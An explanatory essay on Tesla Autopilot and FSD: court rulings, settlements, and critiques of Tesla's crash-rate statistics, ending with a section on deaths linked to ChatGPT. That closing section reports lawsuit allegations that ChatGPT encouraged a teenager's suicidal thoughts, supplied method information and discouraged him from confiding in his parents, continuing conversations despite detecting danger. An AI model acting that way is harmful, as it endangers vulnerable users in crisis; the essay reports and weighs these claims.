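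The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the name by not objecting to it for years, as Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* reports. This might justify a lighter penalty, but it has no bearing on whether buyers were misled.

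An administrative law judge found against Tesla in November 2025 and recommended suspending its licence to sell cars for 30 days. In December California's DMV agreed that Tesla had broken state law but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) notes that Tesla had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that the driver must supervise.

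By then Tesla had already gone further than the order required and dropped Autopilot from new cars in the United States and Canada. Buyers there who want self-steering have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which cost $99 a month in February 2026, after Tesla ended outright purchases at $8,000. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) called this convenient for Tesla because it moved owners toward the product they have to pay for. The only self-steering system Tesla now sells to new American customers has a name that, apart from the word "Supervised", suggests more capability than "Autopilot" did.

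## How courts have divided the blame

When a family sues over a death, a jury has to decide whether Tesla is legally responsible for that crash and how much it should pay. NHTSA instead looks for defects across whole fleets of cars, and the NTSB doesn't assign fault. By September 2026, only one jury was known to have held Tesla partly responsible for a death linked to Autopilot, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida.

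### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. He was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. With Autopilot on, the car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the Tahoe.

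McGee had his foot on the accelerator. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) wrote that he had been overriding the cruise control for at least 20 seconds, with a hand on the wheel.

He had also ignored Autopilot's warnings often enough to get 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he had owned the car, including one on that same drive. Each strikeout switched Autopilot off, but he could get it back by putting the car in park and then in drive again.

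### What the jury had to decide

The family and Angulo claimed that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly about relying on it. They sued under strict liability, so they had to prove that a defect in the car's design or warnings was a cause of the harm, but not that Tesla had been careless.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. Under either test, driver carelessness that Tesla could have foreseen doesn't automatically excuse the design.

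The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three alternatives that the plaintiffs proposed. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, or made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla defended its warnings by saying that the owner's manual and on-screen prompts told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, according to the legal study site Quimbee. Tesla said McGee hadn't read the manual.

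A jury can hold a manufacturer liable for a death even if the defect wasn't the only cause. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reports that the jury found the defect and McGee's negligence were each a "legal cause" of the harm. The jury then had to divide the fault between Tesla and McGee.

### From $329 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025, after deliberating for about seven hours, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded compensatory damages, which pay for the harm, and punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

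| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensatory, Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensatory, Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Tesla owes only its 33% share of the $129 million in compensatory damages, or $42.57 million. The other $86.43 million is McGee's share. He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum and wasn't a defendant, so the jury could assign him fault but couldn't order him to pay. The punitive damages were for Tesla's conduct alone, so Tesla owes all of them.

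The $243 million is about three quarters of the total, because Tesla's one-third share of the fault reduced only the compensatory damages. FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss* incorrectly described it as one third.

The 33% is the jurors' judgement about responsibility. It doesn't measure Autopilot's share of the physical cause or the probability that it mattered. As with Huang's death in Mountain View, the driver's inattention and the car's design could each have been necessary for the crash. Courts still divide the fault because they have to divide the damages. It would make no sense for a tally of deaths to count Benavides Leon as a third of an Autopilot death.

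Tesla could have avoided the verdict for much less. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and Tesla refused, Fortune (2025) reported.

### Tesla's case against the verdict

In its motion, Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. He had driven the route dozens of times, and agreed that on those drives the car had stopped at that sign only because he braked. That is good evidence that he didn't expect Autopilot to stop for the sign, but he may still have expected it to brake for an obstacle. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash like this one and so thought he could use his phone.

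Tesla wrote that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed and with his foot on the accelerator, and that automatic braking at the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. If that is true, the plaintiffs' claim that the car should have braked for the Tahoe is weak. The argument is less effective against some of their other theories.

The strikeouts are a bigger problem for Tesla. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. McGee had struck out on that drive, so a lockout lasting the rest of the trip would have left him steering for himself, and a driver who has to steer is less likely to search the floor for a phone. Tesla called this speculation. Any claim about what a driver would otherwise have done is partly speculative, but this seems a reasonable inference for a jury to draw.

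Nobody outside the jury room can tell how much weight the jurors gave each theory. Tesla argued that it should get a new trial if the evidence for any one theory was insufficient.

Tesla also denied any defect. It wrote that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and that only the Cadillac CT6 limited where drivers could use it. Only four cars used a camera to watch the driver. These numbers suggest that Tesla was following normal practice, though the Cadillac shows that a carmaker could restrict the system by location. Tesla argued that the Cadillac was not comparable because it was a hands-free car. Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the car was made, but they can still find a defect.

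Tesla also complained that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Musk's statements, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the crash data. It had some grounds for objecting to the evidence about Musk's statements because, according to Hanson Bridgett, the court had called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking them out of context.

Tesla wrote in August 2025 that the judge had rejected the claim that the company had withheld evidence in bad faith. But according to Electrek, she sanctioned the company in October for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, because an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist.

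### The judge's ruling and the appeal

On 20 February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. On a motion like this, a judge reads the evidence in the winning side's favour and asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, so her ruling doesn't mean she would have chosen 33% herself.

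Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. They argue that verdicts like this one will discourage companies from adding safety features, because a company that adds one can be sued for not adding more.

The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the award. To grant them, the jury had to find "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the judge defined as conduct reckless enough to show conscious disregard for people's lives. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that punitive damages are hard to reconcile with strict liability, which requires no fault, but concedes that Florida courts have sometimes allowed them in strict-liability cases.

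Tesla has a better argument based on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 ruling in the lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash. A Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages, citing evidence that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards. Tesla says the two cases are essentially the same and that federal courts must follow the state court. The ruling concerned punitive damages, so Tesla could win this argument and still owe the $42.57 million.

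Tesla also disputes the size of the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". If that means only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the cap is $127.71 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. If it means the whole $129 million, the cap is $387 million, well above the jury's $200 million punitive award. Tesla points out that under the second reading, a company only 1% at fault for $300,000 of harm would owe $3,000 in compensation and could owe $900,000 in punitive damages. It also argues that the Constitution bars punitive damages greater than the compensation it owes, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

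Hanson Bridgett thought it hard to call the award irrational for a company worth about $1 trillion. The $200 million is 0.02% of that. (The firm's own percentage is a hundred times too small.)

The appeal still appears to be pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The court could uphold the award, reduce it, order a new trial or find that Tesla owes nothing.

### The verdicts Tesla won

Two years earlier, in Riverside, California, Tesla had won the first American trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a freeway in 2019, hit a tree and caught fire. The survivors' lawyers argued that a defect in Autopilot had made the car swerve. According to Fortune (2023), Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had turned Autopilot on.

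The jury cleared Tesla on the fourth day of deliberations by a vote of 9–3, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Nine votes is the minimum for a civil verdict in California. The timing and the split contradict Marquette's statement that the jury "had no trouble" clearing Tesla.

The Riverside jury found no manufacturing defect, that is, no fault specific to that car or its software. The Florida plaintiffs argued that the car was dangerous even though Tesla had built it as intended. The two verdicts are compatible because the juries decided different questions. FreightWaves mentions another California verdict for Tesla in 2023.

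### Why settlements establish nothing about cause

Tesla has settled most of the other well-known cases. It settled with Huang's family in April 2024, a day before the trial was due to start, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). In September 2025, weeks after the Florida verdict, it settled two California cases over 2019 crashes. One crash killed a teenager on Interstate 880, and the other killed two people in Gardena when a Model S ran a red light.

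In June 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a car using FSD (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a parked fire truck on a California interstate at about 70 mph with Autopilot on.

Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* calls this pattern "an admission" and says Tesla "lost badly" the one time it let a fatal case reach a jury, but the Riverside case also reached a jury. An innocent company can have good reasons to settle. Suppose Tesla thought it had an 80% chance of winning a case but would owe $243 million if it lost. The expected cost of going to trial would be about $49 million, before legal fees and bad publicity, so settling for less would be rational. Families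 have reasons to settle too, since the plaintiffs who went to trial over the Key Largo crash still don't have a final judgment more than seven years after it.

A settlement isn't evidence of innocence either, because it ends the case before a jury can make a finding. Confidential terms can also keep the amount secret. In the Mendoza case, the judge ruled in May 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading". That meant only that the family's fraud claim was strong enough to proceed, and the case settled before the family had to prove it.

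### One death at a time

The Florida verdict doesn't bind juries in other cases, which will involve different drivers, software and state laws. Outcomes also depend heavily on who is suing. Benavides Leon was a bystander, but most people killed in Autopilot crashes were driving the Tesla, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. If a driver like McGee had died in one of those states and his family had sued, a jury could have made the same finding about Tesla's design and Tesla would have paid nothing. The number of cases Tesla loses is therefore a poor measure of how many deaths its design contributed to.

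The lawsuit over Martha Avila's death in Katy, Texas, also involves a bystander and a driver who pressed the accelerator. Tesla bore a third of the fault in McGee's crash even though he was pressing the pedal, so the override in Katy may not be a complete defence. But the Katy driver pressed the pedal all the way down, in a newer car running FSD, and a Texas jury could easily find him entirely at fault.

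Prosecutors have charged some of the drivers. The driver in the Gardena crash, charged with manslaughter, pleaded no contest and got two years' probation. A criminal conviction at trial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the plaintiffs generally need to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, though Florida's standard for punitive damages is higher. The jury in *Benavides* could therefore have found Tesla liable despite considerable doubt about whether a better design would have saved Benavides. But it heard witnesses from both sides before deciding that a defect was one of the causes of her death, whereas a federal crash report marked "Verified Engaged" contains no such finding.

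## Whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving

Altman's figure is a count of deaths, but judging whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving requires a death rate. This means dividing the deaths by the miles people drove with the system on, then comparing the result with a fair rate for ordinary driving. Tesla has published comparisons since 2016, but most have made its systems look safer for reasons unrelated to how well the car drives.

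### From a count to a rate

Wikipedia's verified tally lists 54 deaths. If people had driven 5 billion miles on Autopilot, the rate would be 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles; if they had driven 10 billion, it would be 0.54. NHTSA's estimate for all US traffic in 2024 was about 1.2, so Autopilot would look worse than average only if people had driven less than about 4.5 billion miles on it.

Tesla hasn't published a current mileage for Autopilot, but older figures give a minimum. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) cites more than 3 billion Autopilot miles by 2020. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman) reports 6.4 billion miles by November 2025 for FSD, which Tesla began developing in 2020. The total is 9.4 billion miles, excluding miles driven on plain Autopilot since 2020. With 54 deaths, that is 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles, about half the national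 rate. Including the missing miles would lower the rate further.

A newer death count raises the fatality rate. The website Tesla Death listed 110 deaths for Autopilot and FSD combined in late October 2026. By July, Tesla had reported more than 17 billion kilometres (10.6 billion miles) of assisted driving, according to IT之家's *特斯拉2025报告* (2026), a Chinese news item. If all of that distance was on FSD, adding the earlier 3 billion miles gives 0.81 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still below average.

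This arithmetic doesn't support the idea that Autopilot is deadlier than ordinary driving, but it is also poor evidence that Autopilot is safer. The death count is incomplete, since federal reports miss some crashes. The national rate also covers motorcycles, old cars and every kind of road, while people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which are much safer per mile. Koopman cites Pennsylvania figures in which ordinary state highways had 6.5 times the death rate of the state's turnpike.

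One mismatch makes Autopilot look more dangerous than it is. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles driven by all vehicles. The volunteers count a death whenever any car in the crash was a Tesla with the system on. If every make were tallied this way, a death in a collision between a Tesla and a Honda would count once for each make, and the tallies would add up to more than the number of people who died. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

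### One death in 130 million miles

Tesla made its first comparison in June 2016, after the Williston crash became public. It wrote that the crash was the first known death in over 130 million miles on Autopilot, while Americans in general had one death every 94 million miles. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) records that Tesla also called the data "unequivocal" and claimed a "statistically significant improvement in safety" over purely manual driving.

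A single death can't support that. With one death in 130 million miles, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about one per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. At the higher rate, Tesla should have expected five or six deaths by then, with only a 2.5% chance of one or none, while at the lower rate there was only a 2.5% chance of any. The evidence was therefore consistent with anything from Autopilot being four times as deadly as average driving to its being more than 50 times as safe.

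The comparison also depended on there being only one death. If the disputed January 2016 death in Handan, China, were counted, the rate would be one death per 65 million miles, which is worse than the national average Tesla used.

Ruling out chance takes a lot of driving. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years without a death to establish, with 95% confidence, a death rate as low as the national average. That is about 275 million miles at 25 mph. Tesla's customers have since driven many times that distance, so chance is now a smaller problem than the differences between miles driven with Autopilot on and miles driven with it off.

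### The 40% drop

In January 2017, when NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, it published what looked like much better evidence. It wrote that Teslas' crash rate, counting crashes in which an airbag deployed, had "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the cars received Autosteer. Musk quoted the line on Twitter the same day. NHTSA didn't publish the number of crashes or the mileage behind the figure.

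Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm in Maryland, requested the data and then sued to get it. The government released it in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The data showed that NHTSA had simply divided the number of airbag crashes by the miles driven. Among 43,781 cars, it had counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterward. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles.

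The error was in the 64.8 million figure. About 28,900 of the cars had been on the road before they got Autosteer, but the data gave the exact mileage at installation for only 5,714 of them. For another 14,260, NHTSA counted 15 airbag crashes from before the installation but no miles. For 8,881 more, it left out the miles between the last reading before the installation and the first one after it, which were 2.6 times the earlier miles it did count for those cars. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate too high, and this inflated the rate before Autosteer more than the rate after it, so the later period looked like an improvement.

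In the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This result isn't reliable either, though critics of Tesla sometimes quote it as the true one. These cars were only 13% of the total, and the firm doubted the data because cars with more miles appeared less likely to have crashed. Also, cars wrecked and scrapped before Autosteer came out couldn't be in the data, which would make the earlier rate too low this time.

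Both calculations counted every mile driven after Autosteer was installed, whether it was on or off, so neither measured the crash rate with Autopilot in use. Some of the cars had also gained automatic emergency braking and other safety features. NHTSA could have compared them with Teslas of the same model years that never got Autopilot, but it hadn't asked Tesla for data on those cars. By May 2018 the agency was calling its own assessment "cursory". The reanalysis removed the evidence that the crash rate had dropped, but it didn't show that the rate had risen.

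### Freeway miles and city miles

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates in 2018. The first report gave one crash every 3.35 million miles with Autopilot and one every 1.92 million without it, according to InsideEVs. Electrek quotes the figures for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, every 993,000 without it and every 702,000 for the United States as a whole. Taken at face value, these figures make Autopilot nine times as safe as the average driver.

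Goodall, a road-safety researcher in Virginia, worked out how much of the gap between Autopilot and manual driving came from the roads. He used Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021 and compared Autopilot with Teslas that people drove by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. He then needed two more numbers:

- An MIT study, mostly of Teslas around Boston, had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles.
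- A national study of 3,500 drivers, whose own cars researchers had fitted with cameras and sensors, had found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it.

The first quarter of 2021 is a good example of the method. Tesla reported 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles. If 7% of those miles were off the freeway and twice as risky, the rate must have been about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. Goodall then calculated the overall rate for the mix of roads in the national study, which was 28% freeway:

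0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The same steps raise the rate for manual driving only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already had a mix close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%.

Across all 11 quarters, Goodall found that Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. In two quarters of 2019, Autopilot did slightly worse than manual driving.

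Goodall also adjusted for age. Drivers under 25 crash far more than others, and they made up 12% of licensed drivers but less than 1% of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey. Giving Teslas the same age mix as the country would raise their crash rates by about 11%. This doesn't cancel the 10% advantage, because the age adjustment applies to Teslas with Autopilot on and off. It matters for comparisons with the general public, which Goodall declined to make because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

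The 10% is a rough estimate. It relies on driving habits around one city in 2018, treats every 55 mph road as a freeway, and assumes that Tesla drivers face the same twofold difference between roads as everyone else. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when crashes are more likely, and Goodall could not adjust for that.

### Tesla's revised figures

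Early in January 2023, Tesla replaced the numbers Goodall had used. It said the old numbers included crashes in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed, crashes it had counted twice, and invalid mileage. The corrected Autopilot rates ranged from 10.8% lower to 12.7% higher than the originals, and were 3.6% lower on average.

The figures for driving without Autopilot changed much more. Tesla had previously given two rates, one with active safety features and one without, but now gave a single combined rate. Automatic emergency braking is on by default at the start of every drive, so nearly all of these miles should have had at least one safety feature running, and the combined rate should have been close to the old rate with safety features. Goodall found that it was close to the old rate without them. For the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles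 with the features and 102.2 without them, and the new combined rate was 101.6.

The revision made Autopilot look much better. In that quarter, its crash rate had been 51% below that of manual driving with safety features, but after the revision it was 79% below the only manual rate Tesla still published.

Goodall calculated that the combined rate for the first quarter of 2020 implied people had driven 6.3 times as far without any safety features as with them, which he called highly unlikely. In most quarters the combined rate was higher than both of the old rates, so no mixture of the two could have produced it. Tesla may have classified the features in a way it didn't explain, or left out data. Goodall didn't accuse the company of manipulating the figures, and there isn't enough in the published numbers to tell which explanation is right.

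### The claim that FSD is seven times safer

Tesla's recent claims are mostly about FSD. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was "10x safer". In November Tesla took Autopilot out of the calculation and lowered the claim to seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. The claimed multiple has since risen. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. By June 2026 Tesla was claiming one every 5.5 million miles, against one every 660,000 for human drivers, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

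In its own data, Tesla counts a crash as a "major collision" if an airbag or a similar single-use restraint deployed. The US average instead counts vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car had to be towed. Tesla says it compared that count with the miles driven by all vehicles, and that it chose this sample because one alternative consisted mostly of crashes with only property damage and another covered only deaths.

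That is a reasonable argument for using the sample, but not for counting every crash in it. Cars often need a tow after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, and the same federal data records which crashes set one off. Reuters pointed this out in an investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished in May. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using only airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison. He found that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes, rather than the ten times claimed earlier.

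The cars differ too, so Benedetti didn't conclude that FSD was three times as safe. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have safety features that older ones lack. Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters the comparison was like boasting that a jet is faster than a World War II bomber.

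Tesla's "US average" for highways is based partly on Tesla's own data. Federal data had no matching breakdown between highways and other roads, so Tesla took the proportions from its own manually driven cars and applied them to the national average. Koopman also suspects that Tesla's highway category leaves out dangerous rural roads. He estimates that this could make a 5.7-fold difference, but the estimate is unsound because it combines death rates on rural roads with collision rates off the highway.

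Tesla has also said that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. Researchers told Reuters that this figure assumes every American vehicle, including trucks and motorcycles, would be replaced by a Tesla running FSD, and that each Tesla would be seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced.

In June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took these criticisms to NHTSA. They asked whether it had ever evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, or requested the data behind them. They also wanted it to make companies disclose the methods, road types and driving conditions behind any public safety claim. The senators suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading comparison on purpose (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The only evidence for this is that a better figure was available, which is also consistent with carelessness.

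Kirkham (2026) reported that Tesla didn't respond to Reuters about the investigation or the letter, and that NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter. The agency had earlier referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising and declined to comment. In March 2022, Tesla responded to the same two senators' criticism of its marketing by saying that its features help customers "to drive safer than the average driver", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Defends Autopilot Safety in Response to Senators*.

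### Teslas compared with other Teslas

Tesla's better argument compares Teslas on FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves. Its explanation of the method calls this the most direct comparison and describes the US average as an estimate with limitations. The comparison removes the problem with towed cars and much of the difference in age, but it also shrinks FSD's advantage. For highways, Koopman calculated that FSD's lead in the November 2025 report falls from 5.9 times to 1.8 times when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

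Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, has the most detailed version. It covers January to October 2025 in North America and gives major collisions per million miles:

| Type of road | FSD | Manual, with active safety features | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
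| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

The FSD figures come from 382 collisions in 1.9 billion miles, so chance can't explain the differences. Road type explains only part of them. FSD's collision rate is 61% lower than manual driving's overall, and still 48% lower when FSD is given the same mix of the four road types. Tesla also spent several months checking the data with the Dutch vehicle authority, which is more outside scrutiny than its American figures have had.

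This is the strongest evidence in Tesla's favour, but it doesn't show that FSD caused the difference. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and that the results are "not causal estimates". Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, so if they take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as manual. The FSD group includes only cars with Tesla's newest computer, while the manual group probably includes older cars, since Tesla mentions no such limit for it. People who pay for FSD may also differ from other drivers.

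These factors could account for the whole gap only if they made the manual miles between 1.7 and 3.2 times as dangerous as the FSD miles on the same type of road. Weather alone is unlikely to make that much difference. A combination of weather, darkness, traffic, older cars and different drivers is a more plausible explanation, but nobody outside Tesla has the data to check.

Takeovers before impact create another bias. Under Tesla's five-second window, a crash six seconds after the driver takes over from FSD counts as manual, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual rate it is compared with. Such cases may be rare. Drivers probably take over and avoid a crash much more often, and that also lowers FSD's crash rate. Tesla openly describes the driver's ability to take over as part of the system's safety. The figures therefore measure a person and a computer driving together, and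 they don't support the claim that the computer drives better than a person.

The same data casts doubt on the small advantage Goodall found for Autopilot. He assumed twice as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it, but for manually driven Teslas in 2025 the ratio was about 3.5. With that ratio, his method turns Autopilot's 10% advantage for 2018 to 2021 into a disadvantage of roughly a third. This check is rough, because Tesla defines highways differently from Goodall and the figures are from a later period, but it shows that whether Autopilot looks safer or more dangerous than manual driving depends on this one uncertain ratio.

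Tesla's European test results are much weaker evidence. Its engineers drove more than 793,000 miles on FSD in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. Customers driving Teslas manually in North America have, on average, about 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so zero is the most likely result even if FSD makes no difference.

FSD's record may also have worsened since. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance on from January to September 2026. Such crashes rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads in a year, which the blog says is faster than mileage grew. Non-highway roads now make up 42% of FSD miles, up from 36%. At the 2025 rates, that shift would raise the overall collision rate by only about 7%, so if FSD's record did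 worsen, most of the change has some other cause.

None of these figures measures deaths. Tesla says its automatic crash data doesn't record whether anyone died. An airbag sensor can't detect that, but Koopman points out that the company has to report deaths to NHTSA and could also count those alleged in lawsuits. A lower rate of airbag crashes doesn't guarantee a lower death rate, because a system could prevent many minor collisions at junctions and still occasionally drive under a truck at 70 mph.

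### What insurers have found

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems. Insurers receive a claim even if the car couldn't send data after the crash, and the claim counts whether the system switched off five seconds or a minute before impact.

In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research group, compared claims for Model S cars with and without Autopilot enabled. According to a summary by Quality Control Systems Corp., cars with Autopilot had 13% fewer collision claims, which pay for damage to the insured car, but the institute found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. Injury claims are more relevant than collision claims to the risk of death.

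Unlike Tesla's figures, the study compared cars over all their driving. Its results therefore didn't depend on where people chose to turn Autopilot on, but they also didn't show whether the system was on in any particular crash. If people used Autopilot for a small part of their driving, even a large effect on those miles could be too small to detect in the total. Buyers who paid for Autopilot may also have been more or less careful drivers than those who didn't.

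According to Koopman, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has concluded that systems like FSD are convenience features rather than safety features. He adds that Teslas' insurance records for injury and medical claims are "lackluster". If FSD prevented most serious crashes, those records should improve as owners use FSD for more of their driving.

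## What it means to say a death is linked to ChatGPT

Altman gave his figure in reply to a DogeDesigner post, shared by Musk, that counted nine deaths "linked" to ChatGPT. Like Altman, DogeDesigner gave no source. Forbes could not verify the numbers, according to Gizbot's *‘Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT’*. As with the Autopilot figure, though, a published figure closely matches the count of nine.

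### Who the nine people were

About two months before the post, Dupré counted "nine publicly-reported deaths tied specifically to ChatGPT" in *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*, an article on the technology news site Futurism. Five were suicides that had led to lawsuits, and two of those five people were teenagers. The post gives the same total and the same number of suicides, and also mentions teenagers, so DogeDesigner probably took the numbers from the article or from something that repeated it.

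Dupré was comparing ChatGPT with a caffeinated lemonade that the restaurant chain Panera had withdrawn after two linked deaths. The article doesn't name the five people in the lawsuits, but court papers do:

| Person | Age | How the death became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Raine | 16 | Lawsuit, August 2025 |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Lawsuit, November 2025 |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Lawsuit, November 2025 |
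| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Lawsuit, November 2025 |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Lawsuit, November 2025 |
| Alex Taylor | 35 | Press report |
| Suzanne Adams | 83 | Press report, later a lawsuit |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | 56 | Press report, later a lawsuit |

That makes eight people, and Dupré doesn't identify a ninth. The caption under the article's photograph says "at least eight deaths". The ninth may be Sophie Rottenberg, whose mother had published an essay about her death a few months earlier. The count of nine may also be a mistake, since the article is also wrong about how Adams died.

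Dupré cites no finding by a court or a coroner for any of these deaths. Five of the accounts come from lawsuits, in which the families' lawyers chose which parts of the conversations to quote, and three come from newspaper reporting. The count was slightly out of date when Musk shared it, because another mother had sued OpenAI that month over the suicide of her 40-year-old son.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that over about seven months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. PolitiFact reports that they call ChatGPT his "suicide coach" and quotes one of its messages to him: "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." OpenAI has answered this case in more detail than any other.

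OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company called his use of ChatGPT "misuse".

Both sides are describing the same conversations, and both descriptions may be accurate. A hundred referrals is good evidence that ChatGPT didn't simply push him toward death. But it also means that the software detected signs of danger a hundred times and still continued the conversation. George McGee's Tesla had also warned him many times before the crash in Key Largo, and the jury still found its design partly to blame.

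Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts show that he was at risk before he started using ChatGPT. But most people who have such thoughts never die by suicide, so his history doesn't show that he would have died anyway.

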